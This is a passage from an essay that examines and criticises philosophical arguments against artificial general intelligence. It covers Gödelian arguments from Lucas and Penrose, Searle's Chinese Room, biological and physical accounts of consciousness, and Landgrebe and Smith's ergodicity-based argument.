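Recognising consistency can be extremely hard. Koellner gives the example of the system made by adding the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, to PA. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no whole number has a certain property, which a computer can check for any given number. If some number did have the property, PA could verify this by calculation, and the enlarged system would contradict itself. If no number has it, the hypothesis is true and the system is consistent. So anyone who could tell whether this system is consistent could settle the Riemann Hypothesis.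 If a mechanist put forward a machine with these axioms, Lucas would be unable to apply his argument to it.

A defender of Lucas might credit an ideal mind with the ability to tell whether any given system is consistent, but this assumes the conclusion, because no computer can do that. Turing's work of 1939 shows how powerful the ability would be. If one keeps adding consistency statements to PA, past the first infinite series of them and on through further ones, one eventually settles every true statement of the form "this computation never stops". Feferman agrees with Penrose that no algorithm can specify in advance all the legitimate ways to continue, but nobody has shown that people can always recognise them.

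Lucas saw that his argument requires human minds to be consistent, and he argued that people may assert their own consistency. Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that human beings are machines, but inconsistent ones. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so there is no truth it can't prove, and Lucas's argument doesn't apply to it. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. He said people give up one side of a contradiction when they notice it and aren't willing to assert just any statement. He added that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all.

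That is a sensible attitude, but step 3 requires knowledge. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory seemed to be plain common sense but turned out to be inconsistent. A programmer could also give a machine the same working assumption about its own arithmetic, as long as the machine didn't count the assumption among its theorems. And even if Lucas knows that he is consistent, he can conclude that F is consistent only if he also knows that he is F.

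### A machine that cannot identify its own program

In "God, the Devil, and Gödel" (1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Lucas would then have an unprovable sentence of his own, but he couldn't pick it out and see that it was true.

Gödel himself allowed, in a 1951 lecture, that some finite rule might produce every axiom that human mathematicians will ever find evident. If so, they could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produced was correct, because that insight would go beyond what the rule produces. He later told the logician Hao Wang that in such a case we either don't know the machine's exact specification or don't know that it works correctly. The second possibility is the relevant one for artificial systems. A company could print an AI system's complete program and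 give the system a copy, and neither would know from this that all the mathematics the system would ever produce was consistent.

Koellner examines this with a formal theory of what an ideal mathematician can know. He is deliberately generous to Lucas. The ideal mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, even those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. She can draw every consequence of what she knows, she is never wrong, and whenever she knows something, she knows that she knows it. In the table, $K$ is the set of statements she can prove, $F_e$ is the set that machine number $e$ can prove, and a $K$ in front of a claim means that she knows it. "Is a machine" means only that she has the same mathematical output as one.

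| Claim | In symbols | Consistent with the theory? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is some machine | $\exists e\,(K = F_e)$ | Yes | William Reinhardt |
| She knows that she is some machine | $K\,\exists e\,(K = F_e)$ | Yes | Timothy Carlson |
| She knows of a particular machine that she is that machine | $\exists e\,K\,(K = F_e)$ | No | William Reinhardt |

In the same way, you can know that somebody in a large crowd shares your birthday without being able to say who. Since the theory is consistent with her being a machine, no argument that uses only its assumptions can reach Lucas's conclusion. Koellner thinks those assumptions cover everything Lucas and the early Penrose state explicitly. A defender of Lucas's argument would have to find a further assumption that a mechanist has no good reason to reject.

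### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas did. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof a human mind could conceive would settle them. Both could be true. The problems he had in mind are about whether equations have whole-number solutions.

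To see why one of the two must hold, suppose an ideal mathematician is equivalent to some machine. She proves only truths, so the machine's formal system is consistent and there is a true sentence G that it can't prove. She can't prove G either, because she proves only what the machine proves, and she can't disprove it, because it is true. So G is a problem she will never solve. Reinhardt proved the disjunction formally within the theory that Koellner uses, and Koellner thinks this vindicates, at least in some sense, Gödel's description of it as a "mathematically established fact".

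Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses every machine, but he didn't claim to have proved it. He thought that either alternative counted against materialism. The brain appears to be a finite machine, so a mind that surpassed all such machines couldn't be just the working of a brain. If instead some problems are unsolvable, mathematics can't be purely a human creation, because creators would know everything about what they had made. A physicalist can accept that second alternative fairly comfortably. Creatures with finite brains can be expected to leave some problems unsolved, and people could be entirely physical even if numbers exist independently of them. The logician George Boolos, in his introduction to the lecture, added that it is "certainly not obvious" what it means to call a mind a finite machine.

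### Penrose and "suppose I am F"

Penrose has defended the argument in two books. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he stressed that mathematicians break a proof into simple, obvious steps rather than follow obscure rules that nobody understands. If an algorithm lay behind those steps, he reasoned, mathematicians ought to be able to understand and trust it, and then they could see the truth of a sentence that it couldn't prove. He concluded that they don't use a "knowably sound" algorithm, where "sound" means that it proves only truths.

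In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) accepts this conclusion but sees no threat to AI in it, because mathematicians might use a sound algorithm that they can't know to be sound. The algorithm might resemble a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians could rewrite such a program as axioms and rules, but the rules might be about as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspecting them that they were valid. Published proofs can be completely clear even if the process that finds them isn't.

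Penrose considers such an algorithm very far-fetched. In a reply to his critics, he argues that it would already have to be right about subtle mathematics that had no bearing on our ancestors' survival (Penrose 1996). He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding instead. But this supports his argument only if understanding is non-computable, which is the point in dispute. A general capacity to learn and reason could be computable and still let people solve problems far beyond those their ancestors faced.

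In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose offered a new argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Here "I am F" is short for "F captures every method of mathematical proof available to humans".

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". Given what I have supposed, F′ is sound too.
4. So G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true, and F′ can't prove it.
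5. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true by supposing that I am F, and F′ was meant to capture whatever I can work out in that way.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers regards this as a much better argument than Lucas's. He thinks it goes wrong at the second step, where Penrose relies on knowing that his own methods are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, Chalmers adapted a theorem of the logician Martin Löb to show that this claim causes trouble by itself. Take an ideal reasoner who is certain that she is consistent, and construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". She can reason as follows:

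- "If I believed S, I would also believe that I believed it. But S is equivalent to my not believing it, so I would believe a contradiction."
- "I am consistent, so I don't believe S."
- "That is equivalent to S, so S is true."

Now she does believe S, so by the first step of her own reasoning she is inconsistent. This happens whether she is a computer or an immaterial soul. Penrose blames the contradiction he reaches on the assumption that he is F. Chalmers shows that a similar contradiction arises without that assumption, and concludes that people may be sound but can't know for certain that they are.

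Penrose replied that a reasoner can safely trust herself if she asserts only sentences of the form "this computation never stops". The paradoxical sentence about belief needn't have that form, so she wouldn't be allowed to assert it. She may still think privately about other things, such as whether she is F. But a defender of Penrose then has to state the rules for her private thinking, and logicians have had great difficulty finding consistent rules that lead to his conclusion.

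Penrose's argument needs notions of truth and provability that apply to sentences which themselves mention truth and provability, and these easily produce paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tried to state the argument in DTK, a system that guards against the paradoxes by marking off sentences with no determinate truth value. He found that two of Penrose's steps are illegitimate because they apply rules to such sentences. Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, argue that both steps become legitimate if the sentences are interpreted as arithmetical, but they still find the argument partly inconclusive. Stern (2018), in *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, shows that no consistent theory can formalise the argument in a straightforward way. He constructs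 a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but he considers the resulting argument implausible because it depends on a "pathological feature".

### Non-computable physics

Penrose expects science to explain the mind. If mathematicians' brains obey physical laws and their understanding isn't computable, then some physical law must be non-computable, meaning that no computer could simulate it. He looks for this law in quantum theory, which allows a particle to be in a superposition, a combination of several states, until a measurement leaves only one. In his view, superpositions collapse to a single state without any measurement, at a rate that depends on gravity. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that such collapses take place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. The non-computable law would determine which state remains, and the result would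 adjust the connections among thousands of nerve cells.

Nobody has found this law. Penrose acknowledged this in 1996, and he described his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable as far from conclusive. In closely related proposals by other physicists, the outcome of a collapse is random, and randomness alone doesn't give anyone mathematical insight. Penrose also admitted that it was hard to see how a superposition could last inside a microtubule, and harder still to see how it could cross the gap between nerve cells. The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland criticised the model at length, in arguments that Penrose and Hameroff called "highly misleading" and in some respects factually wrong. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the warm surroundings of the brain would destroy such a superposition in about $10^{-13}$ seconds, far too quickly for it to affect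 thought. Hameroff and others dispute the calculation, but the proposal remains speculative, and the case for its non-computable part still depends largely on the Gödelian argument.

That argument also creates a problem for the physics. An oracle machine is an imaginary computer with a device that tells it whether any given program will ever stop, which no real computer can do for every program. Penrose points out that Gödel's method also works against oracle machines and a long series of still more powerful ones. By his reasoning, mathematicians can't be any of these, so a physical law that merely gave the brain the powers of an oracle machine wouldn't be enough. He says this leads into "very nebulous areas of mathematical logic". The problem also gives some support to Chalmers's diagnosis, because if the same argument defeats both computable and non-computable accounts of the mind, the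 fault may not lie in supposing that the mind is computable.

### Ideal mathematicians and actual ones

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas's argument, if correct, would refute the view that a machine could have the same cognitive abilities as humans. But the argument concerns an idealized human. Penrose says he is concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle, after correcting every error they could. AGI by the capability definition only has to match real mathematicians, who make mistakes, lose interest in problems and have limited lifetimes. If a formal system did capture the abilities of one such mathematician, its Gödel sentence would probably be too complicated for that mathematician to read.

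Penrose concedes that it may seem "not unreasonable" to think that actual mathematicians are computational although their ideal isn't. He then asks how computational beings could strive towards a non-computable ideal and come close to it. Ordinary software offers a partial answer. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop. But a program can get many cases right by running each program for a while and recognising common kinds of endless loop, and programmers can keep improving it. Mathematicians have likewise settled many questions and left many others open.

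Lucas acknowledged that his argument rules out little. He expected that, for any given piece of mind-like behaviour, engineers would one day be able to build a machine that reproduced it, and that machines would outdo people in nearly all respects. He denied only that one machine could reproduce all such behaviour. He even allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might answer its own Gödel question. He would then say that it wasn't a machine "within the meaning of the act", and that its builders had created a mind. Someone who had forecast AGI would count such a system as AGI.

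Penrose does think that a computer's behaviour would reveal its lack of understanding, so he has to say more. According to Penrose, Maudlin's review of *Shadows*, *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995), objected that a person's total output over a lifetime is finite, so some program could reproduce it. Penrose answered that such a program would need an absurdly large store of prepared replies, and that whoever compiled them would already have to understand the mathematics. He is right that nobody could build AGI like that. But Maudlin's objection shows that Gödel's theorem alone doesn't rule out any finite performance, so Penrose needs a further premise about computers of a practical size. His premise is that a computer without genuine understanding "will (at least in most cases) eventually be found out" by sensitive enough questioning. This is a prediction about how machines behave, and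 it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Feferman also believed that machines can't share mathematicians' understanding, though he thought Gödel's theorem gave no support for this. He found several technical errors in *Shadows*, and judged that correcting them would neither strengthen nor weaken Penrose's case. His own reason was that mathematicians work differently from machines modelled on formal systems. Such a machine would generate every possible proof in turn until one ended with the desired theorem, whereas mathematicians rely on experience, rough reasoning and flashes of insight. This describes mathematicians well, but it is an argument only against machines that search exhaustively, and by 2026 AI systems were producing new proofs in research mathematics without doing so.

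## Arguments that machines cannot understand or be conscious

Penrose expected sensitive questioning to expose any machine that lacked understanding, but John Searle thought a machine might pass every such test and still understand nothing. Searle (1980) argued for this in *Minds, brains, and programs* with the Chinese Room thought experiment, which is still one of the best-known arguments against machine understanding.

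### The Chinese Room

Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things. He did not object to weak AI, the view that the computer gives people "a very powerful tool" for studying the mind. Many people now use "weak" and "strong" to mean narrow and general, but Searle's distinction does not depend on how many kinds of task a program can do.

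His example was a program that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burned, and he storms out without paying. People who read the story infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though that isn't in the text. Schank's program could give the same answer, because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that it understood the story.

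Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules telling him which symbols to hand back in response to which others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story and another questions, or that they call what he hands back answers. Eventually he and the people who write the rules become so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". He also answers questions in English, and to the people outside both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

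According to *The chinese room argument*, an overview of the debate, Searle's formal derivation dates from 1984. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols according to the symbols' shapes.
2. Minds have semantics. Thoughts are about things, such as hamburgers.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

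The room is meant to support the third premise. The conclusion is narrower than people often suppose: Searle denied only that anything could think just by running the right program. He accepted that machines can think, since people are machines and they think. He also held that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that perhaps something with a different chemistry could too.

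### Systems, robots and water pipes

When Searle presented the argument in Berkeley, people replied that the man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook and scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He added that if the right kind of input, output and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

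Having the man memorise the rules doesn't settle the matter as quickly as Searle thought. The man can write down the correct answer when asked in Chinese what happened to the hamburger, but he has no idea when asked in English. He now has two sets of abilities that hardly interact, so what he can report in English is poor evidence about the other set. Searle anticipated this objection and said that the Chinese "subsystem" knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man knows as he follows the rules, and the dispute is over whether anything else in him knows more. Searle could fairly complain that his opponents also beg the question if they treat correct answers as proof of understanding.

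The reply from Yale was to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and working limbs, so that its symbols are connected to real hamburgers. Searle pointed out that this already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself in the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and does the same work as before. Many philosophers think, however, that a symbol's meaning depends partly on its causal connections with the world. If so, his ignorance of those connections needn't matter, just as a person can see something without any single nerve cell knowing what it is.

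Searle also considered a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man carrying out the simulation by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but he thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but lack the brain's power to produce understanding.

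The machine succeeds in all these cases. If the room gave clumsy answers, anyone could blame the rulebook, and the story would show nothing about programs in general. Searle said that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind until we learned how it worked. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a program to fail at any task, and neither does the Vatican's denial that AI can think.

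Most philosophers agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 67% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards this view, and about 18% accepted or leaned towards the view that it does. But about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and about 27% rejected or leaned against it. Many philosophers evidently don't think Searle's argument rules out conscious machines. Both results predate ChatGPT, and neither question was about what machines will be able to do.

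### Consciousness as a property of living things

Recent arguments are more often about consciousness than understanding. A being is conscious, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that being. The arguments are usually against computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware runs it.

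The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware, but Seth finds no such division in the brain. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons by spreading freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties their signals to their survival.

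Seth also bases his doubt on energy use. A computer has to keep correcting errors so that every 1 stays a 1, and this takes a lot of energy as programs grow. Brains use so little energy that Seth doubts they can work this way. If they compute at all, he thinks their computations probably can't be separated from the particular tissue that performs them.

Seth's own account of consciousness starts from predictive processing, the theory that people perceive the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the body itself and help keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth links emotions, which feel good or bad, to this regulation. Individual cells also maintain and rebuild themselves, which computers don't do, and he suspects that experience depends on self-maintenance at every level. A simulation of all this might not be conscious,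 just as "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer," he writes. But a simulated calculator really does add, and functionalists think consciousness is like addition in this respect.

Their best-known reply is a thought experiment, which Chalmers has developed, in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so her behaviour never changes. If silicon can't support consciousness, her experience must fade or vanish at some point while she goes on describing it as before. Seth answers, following Ned Block, that this begs the question, since someone who thinks the material matters will expect her experience to change, perhaps without her noticing. He also doubts that perfect replacements are possible, because neurons do much more than respond to inputs.

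Those are reasonable answers to a thought experiment, but they leave open which parts of biology matter. If a neuron's firing both carries a signal and protects the cell, experience might depend only on the signal. Seth doesn't claim to have disproved functionalism. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but would become more plausible if engineers made AI more like a brain or a living thing.

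Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, is much less doubtful about machine intelligence than about machine consciousness. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, so a good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may count as intelligence. He calls today's systems "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways", and expects them to get smarter.

### Computation as a description

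Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who writes that his conclusions are his own, tries to refute functionalism without relying on biology. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, starts from the standard definition of what it is for a physical object to carry out a computation. Suppose that the laws of physics take the object from state $p$ to state $p'$, and that the rules of the computation lead from step $A$ to step $A'$. The object carries out that step if there is a mapping $f$ from physical states to abstract ones such that

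$$f(p) = A \quad \text{and} \quad f(p') = A'$$

In a calculator, $p$ might be a pattern of voltages and $A$ the number 7. Lerchner asks where $f$ comes from. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it doesn't affect the computation because the designer treats both voltages as the same symbol. The same series of voltages could also represent a melody, the melody played backwards or a stream of share prices. He concludes that a physical process counts as a computation only if a conscious being, whom he calls a mapmaker, assigns symbols to its states.

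Functionalists think physical processes carry out computations and some computations produce consciousness. Lerchner puts consciousness before computation. He argues that certain physical processes produce experience, conscious beings form concepts from their experience, and only then can they assign symbols to those concepts, so computation can't have produced conscious beings. He thinks giving a computer a robot body wouldn't make it conscious, because its program would still work on numbers that somebody else had defined.

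Lerchner's argument resembles Ross's argument that a calculator's record fits many rules, although Lerchner takes consciousness to be wholly physical. A functionalist can reply that a chip's organisation doesn't depend on anyone's labels. The next gate in the circuit reacts to 2.0 and 2.1 volts in the same way, whether or not anyone is observing. Lerchner's melody is also only a single run of a device. A computer has to respond correctly to every input it might receive, and far fewer interpretations fit all those responses. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a mechanism's own organisation fixes its computational states. Lerchner answers that someone outside the mechanism still has to group the voltages into a finite alphabet.

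Even if he is right about that, he may only have shown something about the word "computation". A functionalist can say that consciousness depends on the causal organisation that a computational description captures, and that this organisation exists whether or not anyone describes it, just as a river exists whether or not anyone maps it.

Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because anything hurts. But neurons also fire when a voltage crosses a threshold. He would say that pain in a living body is itself a physical process and so can have physical effects. He would then need to explain which physical processes are experiences, and why no process in a chip is one. He does allow that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution.

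His argument does not limit how well AI can reproduce human behaviour. He expects increasingly capable systems and recommends treating AGI as "a powerful, but inherently non-sentient tool".

### The same behaviour from different wiring

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*. On this theory, consciousness depends on how a system is physically put together. Roughly, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a single whole, in a way that can't be explained by taking the parts separately.

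In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi, worked out what this implies for computers. They studied pairs of systems made of simple on/off units. One system in each pair was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other so exactly that the two were functionally equivalent. By the theory's standards, the two could still differ in what, if anything, they experienced, whatever the simulated system did. This is less surprising given that a computer keeps the same wiring whatever program it runs. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly by simulating the neurons in a brain, without having human experience.

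This argument is vulnerable because it assumes the theory is true, and neuroscientists are sharply divided over whether it is. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) had already challenged the theory's supporters for denying machine consciousness, using versions of the neuron-replacement thought experiment and pointing to tensions in how the theory treats self-knowledge.

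Views of this kind have difficulty explaining how people know they are conscious. Suppose a woman says "I know I'm conscious", and a computer simulating her brain produces the same words. According to the theory, she may be right and the computer wrong. But this difference had no effect on what either of them said, so it is hard to see how her statement could be evidence that she is conscious. A defender can answer that she knows by having the experience. But scientists who study consciousness have to rely on people's reports, so they need some reason to trust those reports. Shanahan proposed waiting until human-level AI exists before deciding whether to call it conscious. He didn't want to reject the theory outright or to champion functionalism.

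Findlay and colleagues evidently don't regard a lack of consciousness as an obstacle to building AGI, since they begin by remarking that progress in machine learning and computing power suggests that AGI is within reach.

### From no mind to no danger

The statistician William Briggs goes much further in *The Paper Test Shows Why AGI Is Not Possible*. He asks readers to write down every 1 and 0 in a computer on a big piece of paper, then write the new state on another sheet after each tick of the computer's clock. Flipping through the stack like a flipbook would show everything the computer did. Paper isn't alive, intelligent or conscious, and Briggs thinks that using electricity instead changes nothing. He infers that AI will never reach AGI, and that there is therefore "no reason for panic" or even concern.

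Some readers objected that one could list the atoms in a brain in the same way. Briggs replied that a brain has no clock and no discrete states to write down, because its activity is continuous.

As an argument about consciousness, the paper test is much like Searle's water pipes, and a functionalist would answer it in much the same way. It is a worse argument against AGI, because Briggs treats the paper's intelligence, will and consciousness as a single question. If a computer designed a bridge and people worked through the same program on paper, the last sheet would contain the same design, and the bridge would carry the same load. The work might take them millions of years. Briggs says that speed doesn't matter, and perhaps it doesn't matter for consciousness, but a bank is in far more danger from an intruder who can find a flaw in its software in an hour than from one who needs a million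 years.

Briggs can therefore conclude at most that AGI is impossible under the mental definition, but people who worry about AI mostly worry about what it will do. His point about continuous brains doesn't strengthen his case, since a machine needn't work like a brain to do a person's job.

Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, shares Briggs's view of machine minds but draws the opposite conclusion about danger. Belrose, who used to research how AI systems work internally, holds that AI can never become conscious, "no matter how intelligent it becomes", because people can copy a program, reset it and run it again, whereas an organism has a single history that nobody can undo. He compares this with the difference between a real dollar bill and a counterfeit, which depends on where each came from. A perfect counterfeit still buys just as much, and Briggs overlooks the parallel possibility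 that a machine could be just as capable without being conscious. Belrose assumes no limit on the intelligence of future AI and, "barring divine intervention", sees nothing to stop it from wiping out humanity.

### Whether understanding affects performance

Briggs's inference would work if a machine without a mind were bound to fail at something important. The best reason to think it would fail comes from unfamiliar situations. Schank's program could answer questions about the hamburger because people had given it information about restaurants. Suppose the hamburger was really a wax model from the window display. Anyone who knows what wax and teeth are can work out what happens when the customer bites into it, even if they have never heard such a story. A system that has only learned which words usually go together may lack the knowledge to work it out. Ordinary jobs often produce odd cases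 like this, so the system will eventually make a mistake that a person wouldn't.

This is a serious argument, and it supplies the bridging premise that Searle's lacks. But the understanding it describes is a testable ability to apply knowledge to new cases, and Searle gives no reason to think that programs can't have it. His room must have it, because a native Chinese speaker could answer the question about the wax, and the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Anyone who uses both arguments has to say that nobody could write such a good rulebook. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the difference between syntax and semantics.

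A second attempt relies on consciousness. Lerchner argues that experience must have physical effects, since a person who says "I am in pain" moves the air. If he is right, consciousness may well have been useful to our ancestors. Some medical evidence also suggests that consciousness is useful. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the brain's visual areas, can often guess where an object is while insisting that they see nothing, yet they seldom use this ability without prompting. Seth allows that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence, but he thinks it plausible that neither logic nor the laws of nature require the two to go together. His one example is of an experience that requires intelligence, since he suggests that nobody could feel regret without being able to compare different plans.

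Even if consciousness serves a useful function in people, a machine might perform that function by other means, just as chess programs win without wanting to. Blindsight shows how a human brain performs after losing a part it normally relies on, so it is poor evidence about a system that never relied on that part.

Seth also mentions a possibility that would avoid this objection. Some forms of intelligence might need patterns of activity that occur only in living tissue and that computers can never simulate well enough. He cites the biologist Michael Levin, who argues that living material gives access to abilities that other materials can't provide. Such a premise would rule out substitutes, as a successful argument against AGI must. But Seth doesn't name a task that computers would fail at, and the argument no longer depends on consciousness, because the obstacle would be the difficulty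 of reproducing what living tissue does, whether or not the tissue feels anything.

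## Arguments that living intelligence cannot be modelled or learned

Some opponents of AGI argue from the difficulty of reproducing what living things do, whether or not those things feel anything. The fullest argument of this kind comes from Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and they don't appeal to a soul or to consciousness. They count a system as AGI if its intelligence at least equals that of humans, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. They conclude that nobody will ever build a machine with the general cognitive performance of even a crow.

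### The argument from complex systems

The book's argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
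5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a report on a seminar they gave in Lugano, lists the motion of the planets and a combustion engine as logic systems, and the climate, the stock market and living organisms as complex ones. In a complex system, the way the parts affect one another depends on the context. Energy keeps flowing through the system, so it never reaches equilibrium. The system also evolves, which changes the range of states it could be in.

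Scientists can model complex systems, but only for limited purposes. Weather forecasts, for example, are detailed and reliable for a few days and become vague after that. Landgrebe and Smith think human intelligence comes from a system of this kind, a living person in a natural and social environment. A computer can only run mathematical models, so they conclude that without an adequate model of this system, no amount of computing power will reproduce what it does. They grant that an LLM is a partial model that can produce mostly correct syntax, but deny that anyone could model the whole system.

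### Ergodicity

In their paper of October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith give the argument a formal core, which is a concept from physics and probability theory called ergodicity. If you roll one fair die six thousand times, the average score will be close to 3.5. If you roll six thousand dice once each, the average will also be close to 3.5. Roughly, a process is ergodic if these two kinds of average agree in the long run, so that one sufficiently long history is a good guide to all the histories there might have been. For a quantity $X(t)$ that varies over time, the condition is

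$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

The left side is the average along a single history, and $E[X]$ is the average over all possible histories.

In the strict definition, a region of possible states is closed off if a system that starts inside it never leaves and a system that starts outside it never enters. A system is ergodic if every closed-off region has probability 0 or 1, which means that different histories don't get stuck in separate parts of the possible states. Landgrebe and Smith's everyday example is an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which each molecule is equally likely, over time, to be anywhere in the bottle. This is no longer true if somebody heats or shakes the bottle.

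They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

so the gamble seems to make people 5% richer per round. But someone who plays for a long time will win about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. The typical factor per round is therefore

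$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$$

which is a loss of about 5%.

After two rounds, someone who starts with £100 has £225, £90, £90 or £36, with equal probability. The average of these results is £110.25, although three of the four leave the player poorer. After a hundred rounds, the average over all possible players is about £13,150, while the median player has 52 pence. About 86% of players have less than they started with, and a few extremely lucky ones keep the average up. The average over many players is therefore a very poor guide to what any one of them should expect.

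### From the gamble to training data

Machine learning also uses an average over past cases to say something about future ones. Suppose that engineers train a program $f$ to answer customers' letters, using $n$ old letters $x_i$ with good replies $y_i$. A function $\ell$ gives a penalty for each bad answer. Training looks for a program with a low average penalty on the old letters. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk:

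$$\text{empirical risk} = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

What the company cares about is the true risk, the penalty to expect on letters that arrive later:

$$\text{true risk} = E_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the letters come from, meaning how likely each kind is. Under suitable conditions, statistical learning theory guarantees that the two risks will be close if there are enough old letters. One condition is that the old and new letters come from the same distribution. If the company starts selling in another country, or a scandal changes what customers complain about, the guarantee no longer holds.

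Landgrebe and Smith think that the distribution always changes in this way for human intelligence. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, that complex systems are non-ergodic, and that nobody can therefore ever draw an adequate sample of the situations a machine will face. Excellent results in training and testing would then not guarantee good performance in use. According to USI, Smith said at the Lugano seminar that the training data must vary about as much as the data the system will later receive, and that nobody can create such a training set for language and the human mind.

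The gap between training and use is a real problem that engineers spend a lot of time on, but it isn't the same as non-ergodicity. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code model it perfectly, and its two factors and their probabilities never change. Anyone who records the factor in each round, instead of the player's wealth, has an ergodic series to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. The warning is fair, but if those systems can't be modelled or learned, non-ergodicity can't be the reason, because the gamble is non-ergodic too.

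Some non-ergodic processes are also easy to learn about as they run. Suppose a drawer holds two trick coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. You take one without knowing which and toss it forever. The long-run share of heads will be either 90% or 10%, while the average over everyone who might reach into the drawer is 50%. This is non-ergodic by the definition above, because each history uses only one coin. But a program can almost always identify the coin from the first ten tosses, and can then predict about 90% of the remaining tosses correctly. LLMs do something comparable when they infer a document's type from its first lines.

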